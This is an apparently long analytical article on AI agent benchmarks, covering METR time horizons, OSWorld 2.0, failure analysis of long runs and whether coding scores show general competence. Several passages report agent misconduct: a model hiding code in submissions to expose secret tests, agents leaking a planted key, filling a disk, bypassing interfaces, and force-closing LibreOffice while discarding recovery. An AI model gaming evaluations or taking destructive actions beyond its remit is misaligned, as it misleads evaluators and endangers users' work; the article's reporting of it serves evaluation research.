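OpenAI's figures for its own research work also show a slower fall than the half-life model predicts. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The half-life model would predict 21% (46% squared) for the longer tasks. In March the figures were 23% and 13%, and the model would have predicted 5% for the longer tasks. But OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give their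 agents, and they may hand over a long task only if it looks suitable.

The half-life is therefore a useful rough guide for tasks near the 50% horizon, but a poor one for tasks many times longer or shorter. There is good evidence that success falls more slowly than the half-life predicts, but little evidence that agents become more reliable during a task.

### Errors that breed errors

To find out what happens within a run, Sinha and colleagues lengthened a task while keeping everything else constant. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common words. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the dictionary.

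All but the two smallest open models tested got almost every first turn right. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake when it had to answer without reasoning first. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, contrary to the assumption that p stays the same.

The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones to control how many were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that length alone reduces accuracy. The more errors they added, the worse the model did on the next turn, an effect they call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which after many mistakes is another mistake. In models with over 200 billion parameters,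 the length of a correct history barely reduced accuracy, but errors in the history still lowered it.

Self-conditioning starts only after a run's first mistake, so it can't explain why so few runs were free of mistakes. In this experiment, a single wrong answer made the run a failure. Self-conditioning matters more in ordinary work, where an agent can often recover from one mistake but may not recover from several.

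Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The leading agents of 2026 generally reason before acting, so self-conditioning probably matters less for them. Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning could add at most six numbers at once with 80% accuracy, while GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. Sinha and colleagues caution that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, since real tasks offer many possible actions and often have several correct plans.

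### Why the latest horizons are unreliable

Since May 2026, when it published its result for Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. When an agent solves most of the long tasks, its horizon depends on a few remaining failures and on the shape of the curve.

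A March note on modelling assumptions (METR, 2026) shows how sensitive the results had become. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, which fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes when METR excluded publicly available tasks. The drop was largely because the model had done very well on a handful of public research tasks, and METR found no sign that it had done so unfairly.

With this curve, an agent's 50% horizon can fall when it succeeds at more tasks. As an experiment, METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. Its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. The few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which raised the predicted success rate on long tasks. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by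 up to 100%.

The human completion times are also uncertain. METR relies on estimates for tasks that nobody completed under timed conditions, and about one in five of these estimates is probably wrong by more than a factor of four. Estimates for the longest tasks are especially likely to be too high, because a task can rank among the longest just because its time was overestimated. METR tried to correct for this and estimated that the leading models' 50% horizons may be about 30% too long, though it couldn't rule out an error anywhere from zero to 60%.

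Cheating made METR's (2026) June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol hard to interpret, because the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new set of METR measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. This should ease the shortage of long tasks, but the human completion times for very long tasks will probably remain rough, because METR has to estimate them.

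Horizons also differ by type of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as operating a computer through its screen. According to a January summary by METR (2026), horizons there were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models had trouble seeing what was on the screen. Agents have since become much better at this, so the gap may have narrowed. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks agents can do. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this, since its agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

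### OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0*, which XLANG Lab and its collaborators released in June 2026, provides the most direct evidence on long desktop tasks. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and about 70% take more than one hour. Most involve two or more applications or websites. The developers wanted the difficulty to come from steps that depend on one another, so they avoided making tasks longer by repeating a short task or joining unrelated ones.

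In some tasks, a new email or chat message arrives during the run and changes what the agent should do. In others, the agent has to ask a simulated user for missing information. Two people completed every task to check that the instructions and grading were fair, and the developers ran several leading agents to look for valid solutions they had overlooked.

A task has 27 checkpoints on average, each a condition that the final state must meet. The binary score is the share of tasks in which the agent met every checkpoint. The partial score is the average weighted share of checkpoints met. These are some of the results with a limit of 500 steps, where "batched" means that the agent could take several actions in one step:

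| Agent | Binary score | Partial score | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one action per step | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one action per step | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253 |

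Claude Opus 4.8 completed about a fifth of the tasks and averaged roughly 43% of the points on the rest. Those points don't measure how useful the incomplete work was. An expense claim that meets most of its checkpoints may still be worthless if the amount is wrong, while a report with one formatting error may take only a minute to fix.

Together, the two scores are further evidence that the steps are not independent. If Claude Opus 4.8 had a 54.8% chance of meeting each checkpoint, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all 27 would be less than one in ten million. It completed a fifth of the tasks because its failures were concentrated in the rest.

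Agents completed a smaller share of tasks as the tasks got longer. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No agent in this comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take between 137 and 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task. Dividing 108 tasks by length leaves few in each group, so the zero could be partly due to chance. An agent with a 10% chance of completing each of 12 tasks would fail all of them 28% of the time.

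These agents failed more than three quarters of the tasks under 45 minutes, so length alone can't account for the low overall score. The step limit doesn't explain it either, at least for GPT-5.5, which scored about 14% whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps.

A different scaffold may help. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides a long task among three roles. A manager keeps a record of the task and chooses the next piece of work, an executor does that piece without seeing the full history, and an auditor inspects the result before the manager marks it as done. Claude Opus 4.7's binary score rose from 20.0% to 34.3% on 34 selected tasks, and Qwen 3.7-Plus's rose from 2.8% to 8.3% on all 108. Each gain amounts to only five or six more completed tasks. Qwen's 2.8% comes from the benchmark's official results, in which it ran without extended reasoning, so the scaffold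 may not account for the whole gain.

Newer models are harder to compare because companies don't always quote the same score. OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra is a partial score, so the matching figure for Claude Opus 4.8 is its partial score of 54.8%, not its binary score of 20.6%. We also can't work out from the 72.6% how many tasks GPT-6 Astra finished. In the table above, two Claude models and GPT-5.5 all have partial scores of about 49%, but their binary scores range from 13.0% to 18.5%. Epoch AI uses the binary score in its chart of the public leaderboard and keeps the partial score separately in its data.

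### Predicting the long score from the short one

Claude Opus 4.8's 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified allows a test of the compounding model. Runs on the original tasks average about 30 steps. If the agent had a constant risk of failure per step, its success per step would be 0.835^(1/30), or 99.4%. With one action per step, it averaged about 190 steps on *OSWorld 2.0*, so the model predicts

0.835^(190/30) = 32%

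Measured by human time, the new tasks are about 48 times as long as the old ones. The prediction is then

0.835^48 = 0.02%

The actual binary score was 18.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 26%. One prediction was too high, and the other was about a thousand times too low.

The predicted success rate also depends on what counts as a step, which is partly a decision by whoever builds the scaffold. With batched actions, Claude Opus 4.8 needed only 103 steps per task, which would imply a success rate of 54%. But those steps contained 482 tool calls, and comparing these with the 30 steps of the original tasks would imply 6%. The actual score was 20.6%. Neither calculation is a fair prediction, because the agent would presumably also have batched its actions on the original tasks.

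*OSWorld 2.0* reports that the leading agents score 79% to 83% on the original tasks and that Claude Opus 4.7 took 318 steps on the new ones. These figures give Opus 4.7 a predicted score of 8% to 14% on the new tasks, and its actual score was 13.9%. The match is probably luck, since the same calculation fails for Claude Opus 4.8.

An agent's risk of failure doesn't rise steadily with the time a task takes a human, partly because many failures on the short tasks have nothing to do with length. An agent may misread an ambiguous instruction, lack a particular skill or be graded by a faulty checker, and these problems don't recur every two minutes. GPT-5 in Agent S3 never solved about 80 of OSWorld's 361 tasks in ten runs, which looks much more like a fixed set of difficulties than a constant risk of failure. The old and new human times also aren't comparable, because the old ones come from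 students new to the software and the new ones are for skilled users.

The number of steps alone doesn't reliably predict success because each step in the new tasks is harder for the agent. It has to combine information from several sources, notice changes and remember what it has already done, and all 27 or so checkpoints have to pass instead of one or a few. These requirements lower the success rate even if the number of steps stays the same, which may be why the prediction of 32% was too high. But the agent can also repair some errors along the way, which raises the success rate. A comparison of two different sets of tasks can't separate these effects.

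Measuring the effect of task length would require testing the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs at each, as Zhao recommends. An evaluator could ask an agent to enter one receipt in an expense claim, then five, then twenty, and finally to submit the whole claim. If success fell much faster than expected from the one-receipt success rate, the extra length would be the likely cause.

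## What goes wrong in long runs?

A success rate doesn't show why an agent failed. To find out, researchers read the run's trajectory and look for the earliest error that made success impossible. Later errors are often consequences of that one. For example, an agent that misreads a receipt at step 40 may, as a result, fill in five fields wrongly by step 200.

### The earliest decisive error

Dong and colleagues applied this rule to the 122 failures that remained in their audit of desktop and web tasks after they set aside wrong verdicts and unclear cases. Their scheme has three tiers. In a planning failure, the agent misunderstands the goal or chooses a strategy that can't work. In an execution failure, the plan is sound but the agent carries it out incorrectly. In a verification failure, the agent doesn't notice what its actions have or haven't achieved.

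| Tier | Earliest decisive error | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Planning: 43 runs (35.2%) | Repeats a failing strategy | 20 |
| | Violates the instructions | 18 |
| | Relies on a feature that doesn't exist | 5 |
| Execution: 17 runs (13.9%) | Picks the wrong place or control on the screen | 9 |
| | Uses a tool wrongly or hits its limits | 6 |
| | Loses information from an earlier step | 2 |
| Verification: 48 runs (39.3%) | Repeats an action that has no effect | 36 |
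| | Stops too early | 8 |
| | Checks the result wrongly or not at all | 4 |
| Other | Fits none of the tiers | 6 |
| Ambiguous | The evidence fits more than one tier | 8 |

In one verification failure, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen kept showing "No Results". Such repetition counts as a planning failure if the agent can't think of another strategy, and as a verification failure if it has a workable plan but doesn't notice that its click did nothing. The reader has to infer which from the agent's recorded reasoning. Repetition of either kind accounts for 56 of the 122 failures, and reclassifying three runs from verification to planning would make planning the largest tier. The ranking of those two tiers is therefore much less certain than the finding that execution failures make up a small share.

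Calling an error decisive also implies that the agent would otherwise have succeeded, and a single trajectory can't show that. A direct test would restart the run just before the error, correct the error and let the agent continue. This would have to be repeated several times because results vary between attempts. Dong and colleagues only read existing records. The two language models that labelled the runs agreed fairly well on whether a failure was genuine (a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) but only moderately on its cause (0.41).

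Some labels need less judgement because anyone with the record of a run can check them. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, separates these labels of visible behaviour, such as whether the agent ran relevant tests before stopping, from diagnoses that also require the results of hidden tests.

Most of the runs that Dong and colleagues read were on fairly short tasks, which gave agents little time to lose information. That may be why only two of the 122 failures began that way. Failures on long tasks could have a different mix of causes.

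### A purchase order whose rules change

In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, the agent acts as an accountant preparing the month's purchase orders. Several teams have asked for equipment and software. The manager has posted rules about budgets, categories, vendors and dates in a chat channel, and has settled some cases in private messages. The agent has to work out which requests qualify and add them to a spreadsheet.

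The rules change while the agent works. A notification appears as it is reading one colleague's request. Later the manager, Sarah, reverses an earlier decision about a camera for the marketing team, which creates an exception to a rule the agent has already read. In another message she corrects two of her own mistakes, raising the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changing the approved hardware vendor to CenTech Solutions. The agent then has to recheck its earlier decisions, because it may have rejected a $1,500 item that is now within budget or approved an item from a vendor that no longer qualifies.

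GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file's underlying code directly instead of using the spreadsheet program. It overwrote a protected row when it should have added the approved purchases as new rows. Claude Opus 4.7 worked mostly through the program's interface and left the protected row alone, but it missed Emily's Salesforce approval, which arrived late. The weaker MiniMax M3 made both mistakes and also filled the form with rejected requests.

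These failures are hard to classify. GPT-5.5's failure could be one of planning (it used a risky method to edit the file), execution (it wrote to the wrong row) or verification (it didn't detect the damage). How to classify Claude's failure depends on whether it never read the approval, read it and disregarded it, or lost track of it. A long task also has many requirements, so an agent that avoids one mistake may still fail because of another, and there may be no single decisive error.

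### Constraints, updates and memory

In many cases, including the purchase order, the agents could operate the software but lost track of the task. They dropped requirements stated at the start, such as a file format or naming rule. They also missed information that arrived later, or read it but didn't revise their earlier work.

When information was missing, some agents guessed. In one task, the agent applies for a document that a student needs for a US exchange visa. The programme costs $18,000, but the student's bank certificate shows only $12,000. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall, asked the simulated user for a new certificate and checked it before submitting. Weaker agents submitted the incomplete application.

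Agents also assumed the work was right once they had finished the last action. In the expense-claim task, one agent read the reimbursement policy, collected the receipts, checked them against bank records and submitted the claim after 492 steps. It scored 0.76 because the location for a daily allowance was wrong and some images were missing from the attachments. It had read the account codes at step 9 and needed them around step 290. The developers attribute many such errors to agents keeping important details only in their condensed reasoning, where the details can disappear before the agent needs them.

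It is less clear how common each problem is. GPT-5.5 labelled the runs of four models from written reports, and people checked its labels. By these labels, the agent drifted from its goal or plan in 42% to 82% of runs, depending on the model, and stopped prematurely in 75% to 83%. The second range is weak evidence about causes, because these models failed 86% to 95% of the tasks, and almost any agent that ends a failed run by itself has stopped with work left to do. Step or time limits seriously affected only one of GPT-5.5's 108 runs, but 26 of Claude Opus 4.7's and 34 of MiniMax M3's.

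*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that agents struggle most with information that is hidden, conflicting or changing. The scores of the two strongest models in this analysis only partly support that. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each completed three of the ten tasks in which new information arrived during the run, a success rate roughly twice their overall rate. Their average partial scores on those tasks, 45% and 46%, were only slightly below their overall averages. Claude Sonnet 4.6's partial score, however, fell from 41.5% overall to 22% on these tasks. Ten tasks are too few for firm conclusions, but the strongest agents may handle updates better than the purchase-order example suggests.

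Ma and colleagues got higher scores with their scaffold, which is indirect evidence that better memory or checking helps. But the scaffold adds both a separate record of the task and an auditor, so the gain doesn't show which helped more.

### How often agents repair their mistakes

*OSWorld 2.0* divided agents' runs into windows of five steps and sorted the activity into 15 categories. Agents spent 15.5% of their activity working out what was on the screen and 9.8% checking results. Recovery and repair together stayed below 7% for every model. Claude Opus 4.7 spent less than 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair.

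Repairing mistakes matters more in long runs because long runs contain more mistakes and because later work builds on earlier results. The agent in the earlier example makes an error on 1% of its steps. If it repaired half of those errors, its success rate over 300 steps would rise from 5% to 22%.

But an agent can spend a small share of its activity on repair and still fix many of its errors. The agent in this example makes three errors on average. If it fixed all three in five steps each, repair would take up only 5% of the run. It is more worrying that agents sometimes noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway.

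Experiments that tell the agent about its errors measure repair more directly. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 61 programming tasks in which a simulated user adds requirements in stages. After each stage, the evaluator tested everything requested so far and reported failures, and the agent had up to two chances to correct them. Agents fully corrected only 15.4% of the stages that failed at first. When they fixed one requirement, another was still unmet in 20.9% of cases.

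Agents also broke things that had worked. Of the requirements that had passed and that the evaluator later retested, 11.4% failed a retest. If four requirements each had an independent 11.4% chance of breaking, all four would still work only 62% of the time.

The 15.4% leaves out errors that agents found and fixed before reporting that a stage was done, so the errors it covers are likely to be the difficult ones. Reports of failures still raised the average success rate from 51.6% to 64.1%, and raised that of GPT-6 Astra, the best model, from 68.9% to 72.1%.

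The same agents did worst, at 40.3%, when they received all the requirements at the start. They may lose track of long lists of requirements, but agents that got the requirements in stages also had more sessions to work on the code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

Software could catch some errors without another model's help. Dong and colleagues propose scanning for repeated actions that leave the screen unchanged, which occurred in 36 of the 122 failures they examined. They haven't tested such a scan, and it would need to allow for pages that load slowly.

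### Tasks that are easy for people

Some failures on long tasks have causes other than length. *OSWorld 2.0* classes a task as easy for people if a skilled user would need less than 30 minutes. It classes a task as easy for agents if five models' average partial score was above 70%, and hard if it was below 30%. Only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents, while 44.4% were hard for them. Length still mattered, since 76.3% of the tasks that take people more than two hours were hard for agents.

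The 11.1% is less dramatic than it looks, because the published percentages suggest that only nine tasks counted as easy for people, which would make 11.1% a single task. The average also seems to include MiniMax M3 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, which have overall partial scores of about 22%. If both scored that low on a task, the average would be below 70% even if the other three models completed it perfectly. Even so, four of the nine tasks were apparently hard for agents, although people could do them in under half an hour.

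In one hotel-booking task, the user has to close an advertisement that moves around the screen. A person can follow it with the mouse, but an agent takes a screenshot, works out where the close button is and clicks there, by which time the button has moved. Better reasoning about the screenshot doesn't solve this. GPT-5.5 completed half of the six tasks with a continuously changing screen, but in at least two of the six it avoided the problem. For example, when asked to play Chrome's dinosaur game, it wrote a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys.

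Other tasks require precise vision. In one, a user who was afraid of spiders wanted them blacked out in a 19-second game video. The agent checked a sample of frames, estimated where the spiders were and wrote a script to cover them. In one segment, it covered the right side of the frame while the spider was on the left. It scored 0.69, although it had chosen a suitable tool and kept the video's length and frame rate. In another task, the agent rebuilt a metal bracket from an engineering drawing. The result looked plausible but had the wrong dimensions and scored 0.35. Better memory alone wouldn't have prevented either failure.

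### Harm that the score leaves out

An agent can also get full marks while causing damage. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, the agent completes a machine-learning project and uploads the code, which includes a file with a planted fake access key, to GitLab. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw the key while reading the code, uploaded the file anyway and later confirmed that it was in the online repository. It scored 1.0, and only a separate safety check detected the leak. If the key had been real, anyone who could see the repository could have used the account.

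In another task, an agent noticed that the computer had about 398 MB of free disk space and still downloaded 372 MB of audio files. The disk filled up, which could have crashed the system. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often agents cause such harm.

In 72 of 216 runs with two models (33%), the developers found that the agent bypassed the interface a user would see, for example by changing system settings, forcing programs to close or calling a website's hidden functions. Claude Opus 4.7 did this in 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in 27. In 30 runs (14%), the agent read data that the program or website doesn't normally display.

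Some of these bypasses, such as forcing a frozen program to close, would worry few users, because people do the same. In the hotel task, GPT-5.5 found a hidden function in the website's code and used it, with the user's login, to open the checkout page for the right room. The user got the requested result, but the agent had skipped the controls customers normally use to choose a room.

Other bypasses put the user's work at risk. While making a presentation, GPT-5.5 repeatedly shut down every LibreOffice window, including any documents the user might have had open. When LibreOffice displayed an option to recover the lost state, the agent chose to discard it and confirmed the choice at a second prompt. It scored 0.75 for the work it finished, but that score doesn't show whether the agent might have destroyed an unrelated document.

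### Do coding agents fail in the same way?

*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparable study of coding agents. It recorded 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified, covering all 500 tasks with five combinations of model and scaffold. It used fixed rules, rather than a reader's judgement, to identify patterns such as a search loop, defined as at least ten searches or file reads in a row without an edit or a test.

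Search loops occurred in 56.1% of failed runs and 41.1% of successful ones. The published counts imply that about 34% of runs with a search loop failed, compared with about 22% of runs without one. But the loops may reflect task difficulty rather than cause failure, since they appeared in 34.2% of runs on the easiest tasks and 67.6% on the hardest. In 1,330 runs on SWE-Bench Pro, search loops were again more common in failed runs than in successful ones, but several other patterns weakened or reversed.

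Skipping a final test was not a sign of failure in these runs, since no recognised test command appeared near the end of 58.2% of failed runs and 63.2% of successful ones. Some of these agents had presumably tested their work earlier. This is consistent with the finding that verification failures are common on desktop and web tasks, because most of those failures were repeated actions that had no effect rather than missing final checks.

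Shu and colleagues also compared failed and successful runs on the same task. When the two runs used the same scaffold but different models, the failed run worked on different functions from the successful one in only 17% to 20% of the comparisons where the rules could identify the functions. Most of these failed agents therefore found the right part of the code but wrote an inadequate fix.

*SWE-Next* (2026) points to the same weakness in runs on its own coding tasks. It attributes 75.7% of failures to the quality of the patch and only 8.7% to searching for the right code. Typically the agent found the right part of the project and made a sensible change, but missed an edge case or other detail. Unlike agents on long desktop tasks, which tended to stop early, these agents reached the step limit in 87.4% of the failures.

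Basic mistakes in using tools have become less common. In *RepoLaunch* (2026), fewer than 4% of failed runs got stuck in a cycle of edits and errors, compared with 23.4% for GPT-4 in the original SWE-agent study, though the two studies used different tasks. Agents still find it harder to reproduce the bug they are asked to fix. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) cites an earlier study that identified this as a weakness of leading SWE-bench agents. If an agent writes a test that doesn't reproduce the bug, the test can pass even though the agent hasn't fixed anything.

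Coding agents and desktop agents both often do most of the work correctly but miss a requirement. Coding agents can often rely on failing tests to reveal the mistake, but the purchase-order agents couldn't.

Percentages from different studies don't show which cause is most common overall, because the categories overlap. *SWE-EVO* (2025), which has agents implement changes described in software release notes, attributes over 60% of GPT-5's failures to not following instructions. A model assigned those labels, and nobody has yet checked them against human judgements. If an agent overlooks a sentence in the release notes and so writes incomplete code, *SWE-EVO* might label this a failure to follow instructions, while *SWE-Next* would label it a poor patch.

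## Do high scores show general competence?

Claude Fable 5 scores 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified. To conclude from this that it is a competent programmer, one has to accept three premises:

1. The tasks represent a programmer's work.
2. A solution that passes the checker is good enough to use.
3. The skill carries over to settings that the benchmark doesn't cover.

The argument that a high OSWorld score shows competence at office work has the same form. Memorised solutions weaken both arguments, but both would need all three premises even if every task were new.

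### How well do the tasks represent the work?

SWE-bench Verified draws on only 12 Python projects and leaves out many of the decisions that programmers make. Every task starts after someone has noticed a problem, judged it worth fixing and described it clearly enough to satisfy three reviewers. The agent never has to choose what to build or tell a user that a request is a bad idea. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that issues and pull requests often involve long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, but the agent can't ask the maintainers anything.

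On OSWorld, the agent works for one user on a machine that the evaluator resets between runs. In an office, several people may edit the same document, and nobody can take back an email that went to the wrong customer. OSWorld 2.0 is closer to office work, but the agent's mistakes still have no lasting consequences.

Every test simplifies, just as a driving test covers only a few roads. A benchmark's simplifications are acceptable if agents still do well when a test includes more of what the benchmark leaves out. Several newer coding benchmarks make it possible to check this.

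### Other programming languages

SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks from 42 projects in nine languages other than Python, graded the same way as SWE-bench tasks. Its developer, Kabir Khandpur, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43% of them, compared with 63% of SWE-bench Verified. The model's success rate ranged from 29% in C and C++ to 58% in Rust. The Rust fixes changed more lines on average, so the size of the fixes doesn't explain why the model did best there.

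Newer models do much better. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, an unofficial digest of Anthropic's June 2026 system card, lists these scores for the two models, which share the same base model:

| Benchmark | Main difference from SWE-bench Verified | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | | 95.5% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Nine other languages | 92.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Larger changes, four languages | 80.3% |
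| SWE-bench Multimodal | Issues that include images | 54.9% |

By November, Anthropic was reporting a score of 96.6% on the multilingual tasks for Claude Fable 5.2, according to LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Multilingual*. Skill at fixing small bugs in Python evidently carries over to other languages.

The gap between SWE-bench Verified and the multilingual tasks shrank from 20 points to about 3, but any gap shrinks as both scores approach 100%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed about 1.5 times as often on the multilingual tasks as on SWE-bench Verified, and the 2026 models failed about 1.7 times as often. The 2026 models failed so few tasks that faulty tasks could account for much of that difference. The multilingual tasks are also small, well-described repairs, with a median of 10 changed lines.

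The lower scores in the table are harder to interpret. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. Models may score lower on SWE-bench Multimodal because they have trouble with images, or because the tasks are harder or faulty for other reasons.

### Open goals and whole programs

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) gave agents a goal instead of a bug report. Each agent writes a program that plays a game, such as poker or a tank battle, against another agent's program. In each of 15 rounds, the agent has up to 30 turns to improve its code. The programs then compete, and the agent receives the logs. It remembers nothing from earlier rounds except what it saved in its project, and nobody tells it what to improve.

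Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified in a list published by the software developer Willison. It also had the best record among eight models in tournaments, winning 69.9% of them, but it didn't win any rounds against a program written by a human expert. Even the best models invented reasons for their losses and changed their code without checking whether the change helped.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of rounds overall, but less than a third of the rounds right after a loss. *CodeClash* interprets this as an inability to reconsider a failing strategy. Part of the drop, however, occurs because a model that has just lost is more likely to be facing a strong opponent, and it faces the same opponent in the next round. All the models tested are from 2025, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

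In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to write a whole program without any existing code to build on. It gets the documentation and a working version of the program that it can run but not read. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite, with a median of 8,635 lines of code. None of the nine models fully reproduced any of them. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. Using the same agent software, mini-SWE-agent, it had solved 82.0% of SWE-bench Verified in Vals AI's tests.

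A week after the paper appeared, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed one program, a score of 0.5%, and that 13.5% of its programs were close to complete by another measure.

The near-zero scores exaggerate how bad agents are at building software. The median *ProgramBench* task has 770 tests, compared with about 50 for a typical SWE-bench task, and an agent must pass every test to complete the task. Customers also rarely need an exact copy of an existing program. GPT-5.4 averaged only 16 model calls per task, although the limit was 1,000 steps, so it might have done better if it had been made to continue. Even so, most of the programs also fell well short of the 95% mark.

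### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

The second premise is that a passing solution is good enough to use. The hidden tests check only how a patch behaves, but a project's maintainers also have to read and maintain the code. METR asked four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review agents' patches as they would any other contribution.

The patches came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. They worked in private copies of the projects and didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason. METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents.

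Maintainers differ in strictness, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR then divided each model's merge rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted a model's work on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate would be 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Adjusted merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below SWE-bench scores, so an agent scoring 60% would have an adjusted merge rate of about 36%. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

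The maintainers rejected some patches for failing to solve the problem or for breaking other code, faults the hidden tests had missed. They rejected others for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

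Someone who just wants a bug fixed might not care about a project's conventions. METR therefore tried a more lenient standard, which accepted a patch if it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The agents' scores were still only about half of their scores on the tests alone, so strictness about final details can't explain most of the gap.

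The exact size of the gap is uncertain. It was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, and one maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so personal taste may matter a lot. Some reviewers may also have recognised the human patches, because these were already part of the project. That would have made the 68% too high and the agents' adjusted results too low. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In a small check, maintainers would have accepted such a patch for only one of 27 issues, but OpenAI's audit suggests that unfair tests are much more common among the hardest tasks.

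The agents in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches. It thinks better prompts could probably fix many of the quality problems, though it didn't test this. The study shows that a passing first draft often needs more work, which matters most to users who plan to merge patches without reading them. Its results don't establish the merge rate for 2026 models.

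Results from two benchmarks by Snorkel AI (2026), a company that sells training data, suggest that code quality remains a problem. One benchmark counts what the company calls "tasteful" solutions separately from basic ones, and Claude Opus 4.7 produced a tasteful solution in 18.1% of its attempts. The other has agents repeatedly extend the same code, with 196 checkpoints across 36 problems. Snorkel AI reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 66% to 74% of the checkpoints by the most lenient measure but 14% to 16% by the strictest.

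### Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others

The best argument for the third premise is that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares 17 benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 if models rank in the same order on both tests and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for tests of the same kind and 0.68 for tests of different kinds, so a model that is good at coding is usually good at other subjects too.

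Psychologists found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and called the shared factor *g*. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for such a factor in AI models and found that all 28 pairwise correlations between eight benchmarks were positive. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calculated the weighted sum of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models. This sum accounted for about half of the variance in scores, and every benchmark had a positive weight.

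SWE-bench scores would be unlikely to follow this pattern if fixing Python bugs depended on a narrow trick. Epoch AI relies on the pattern in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale.

However, the correlations partly reflect progress over time. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Similarly, reading ability and running speed are correlated among children aged five to fifteen because both improve with age, but among ten-year-olds the best readers aren't necessarily the fastest runners. A buyer choosing between this month's leading models is comparing models of about the same age, so the one that scores best on one benchmark may not be the best at other tasks.

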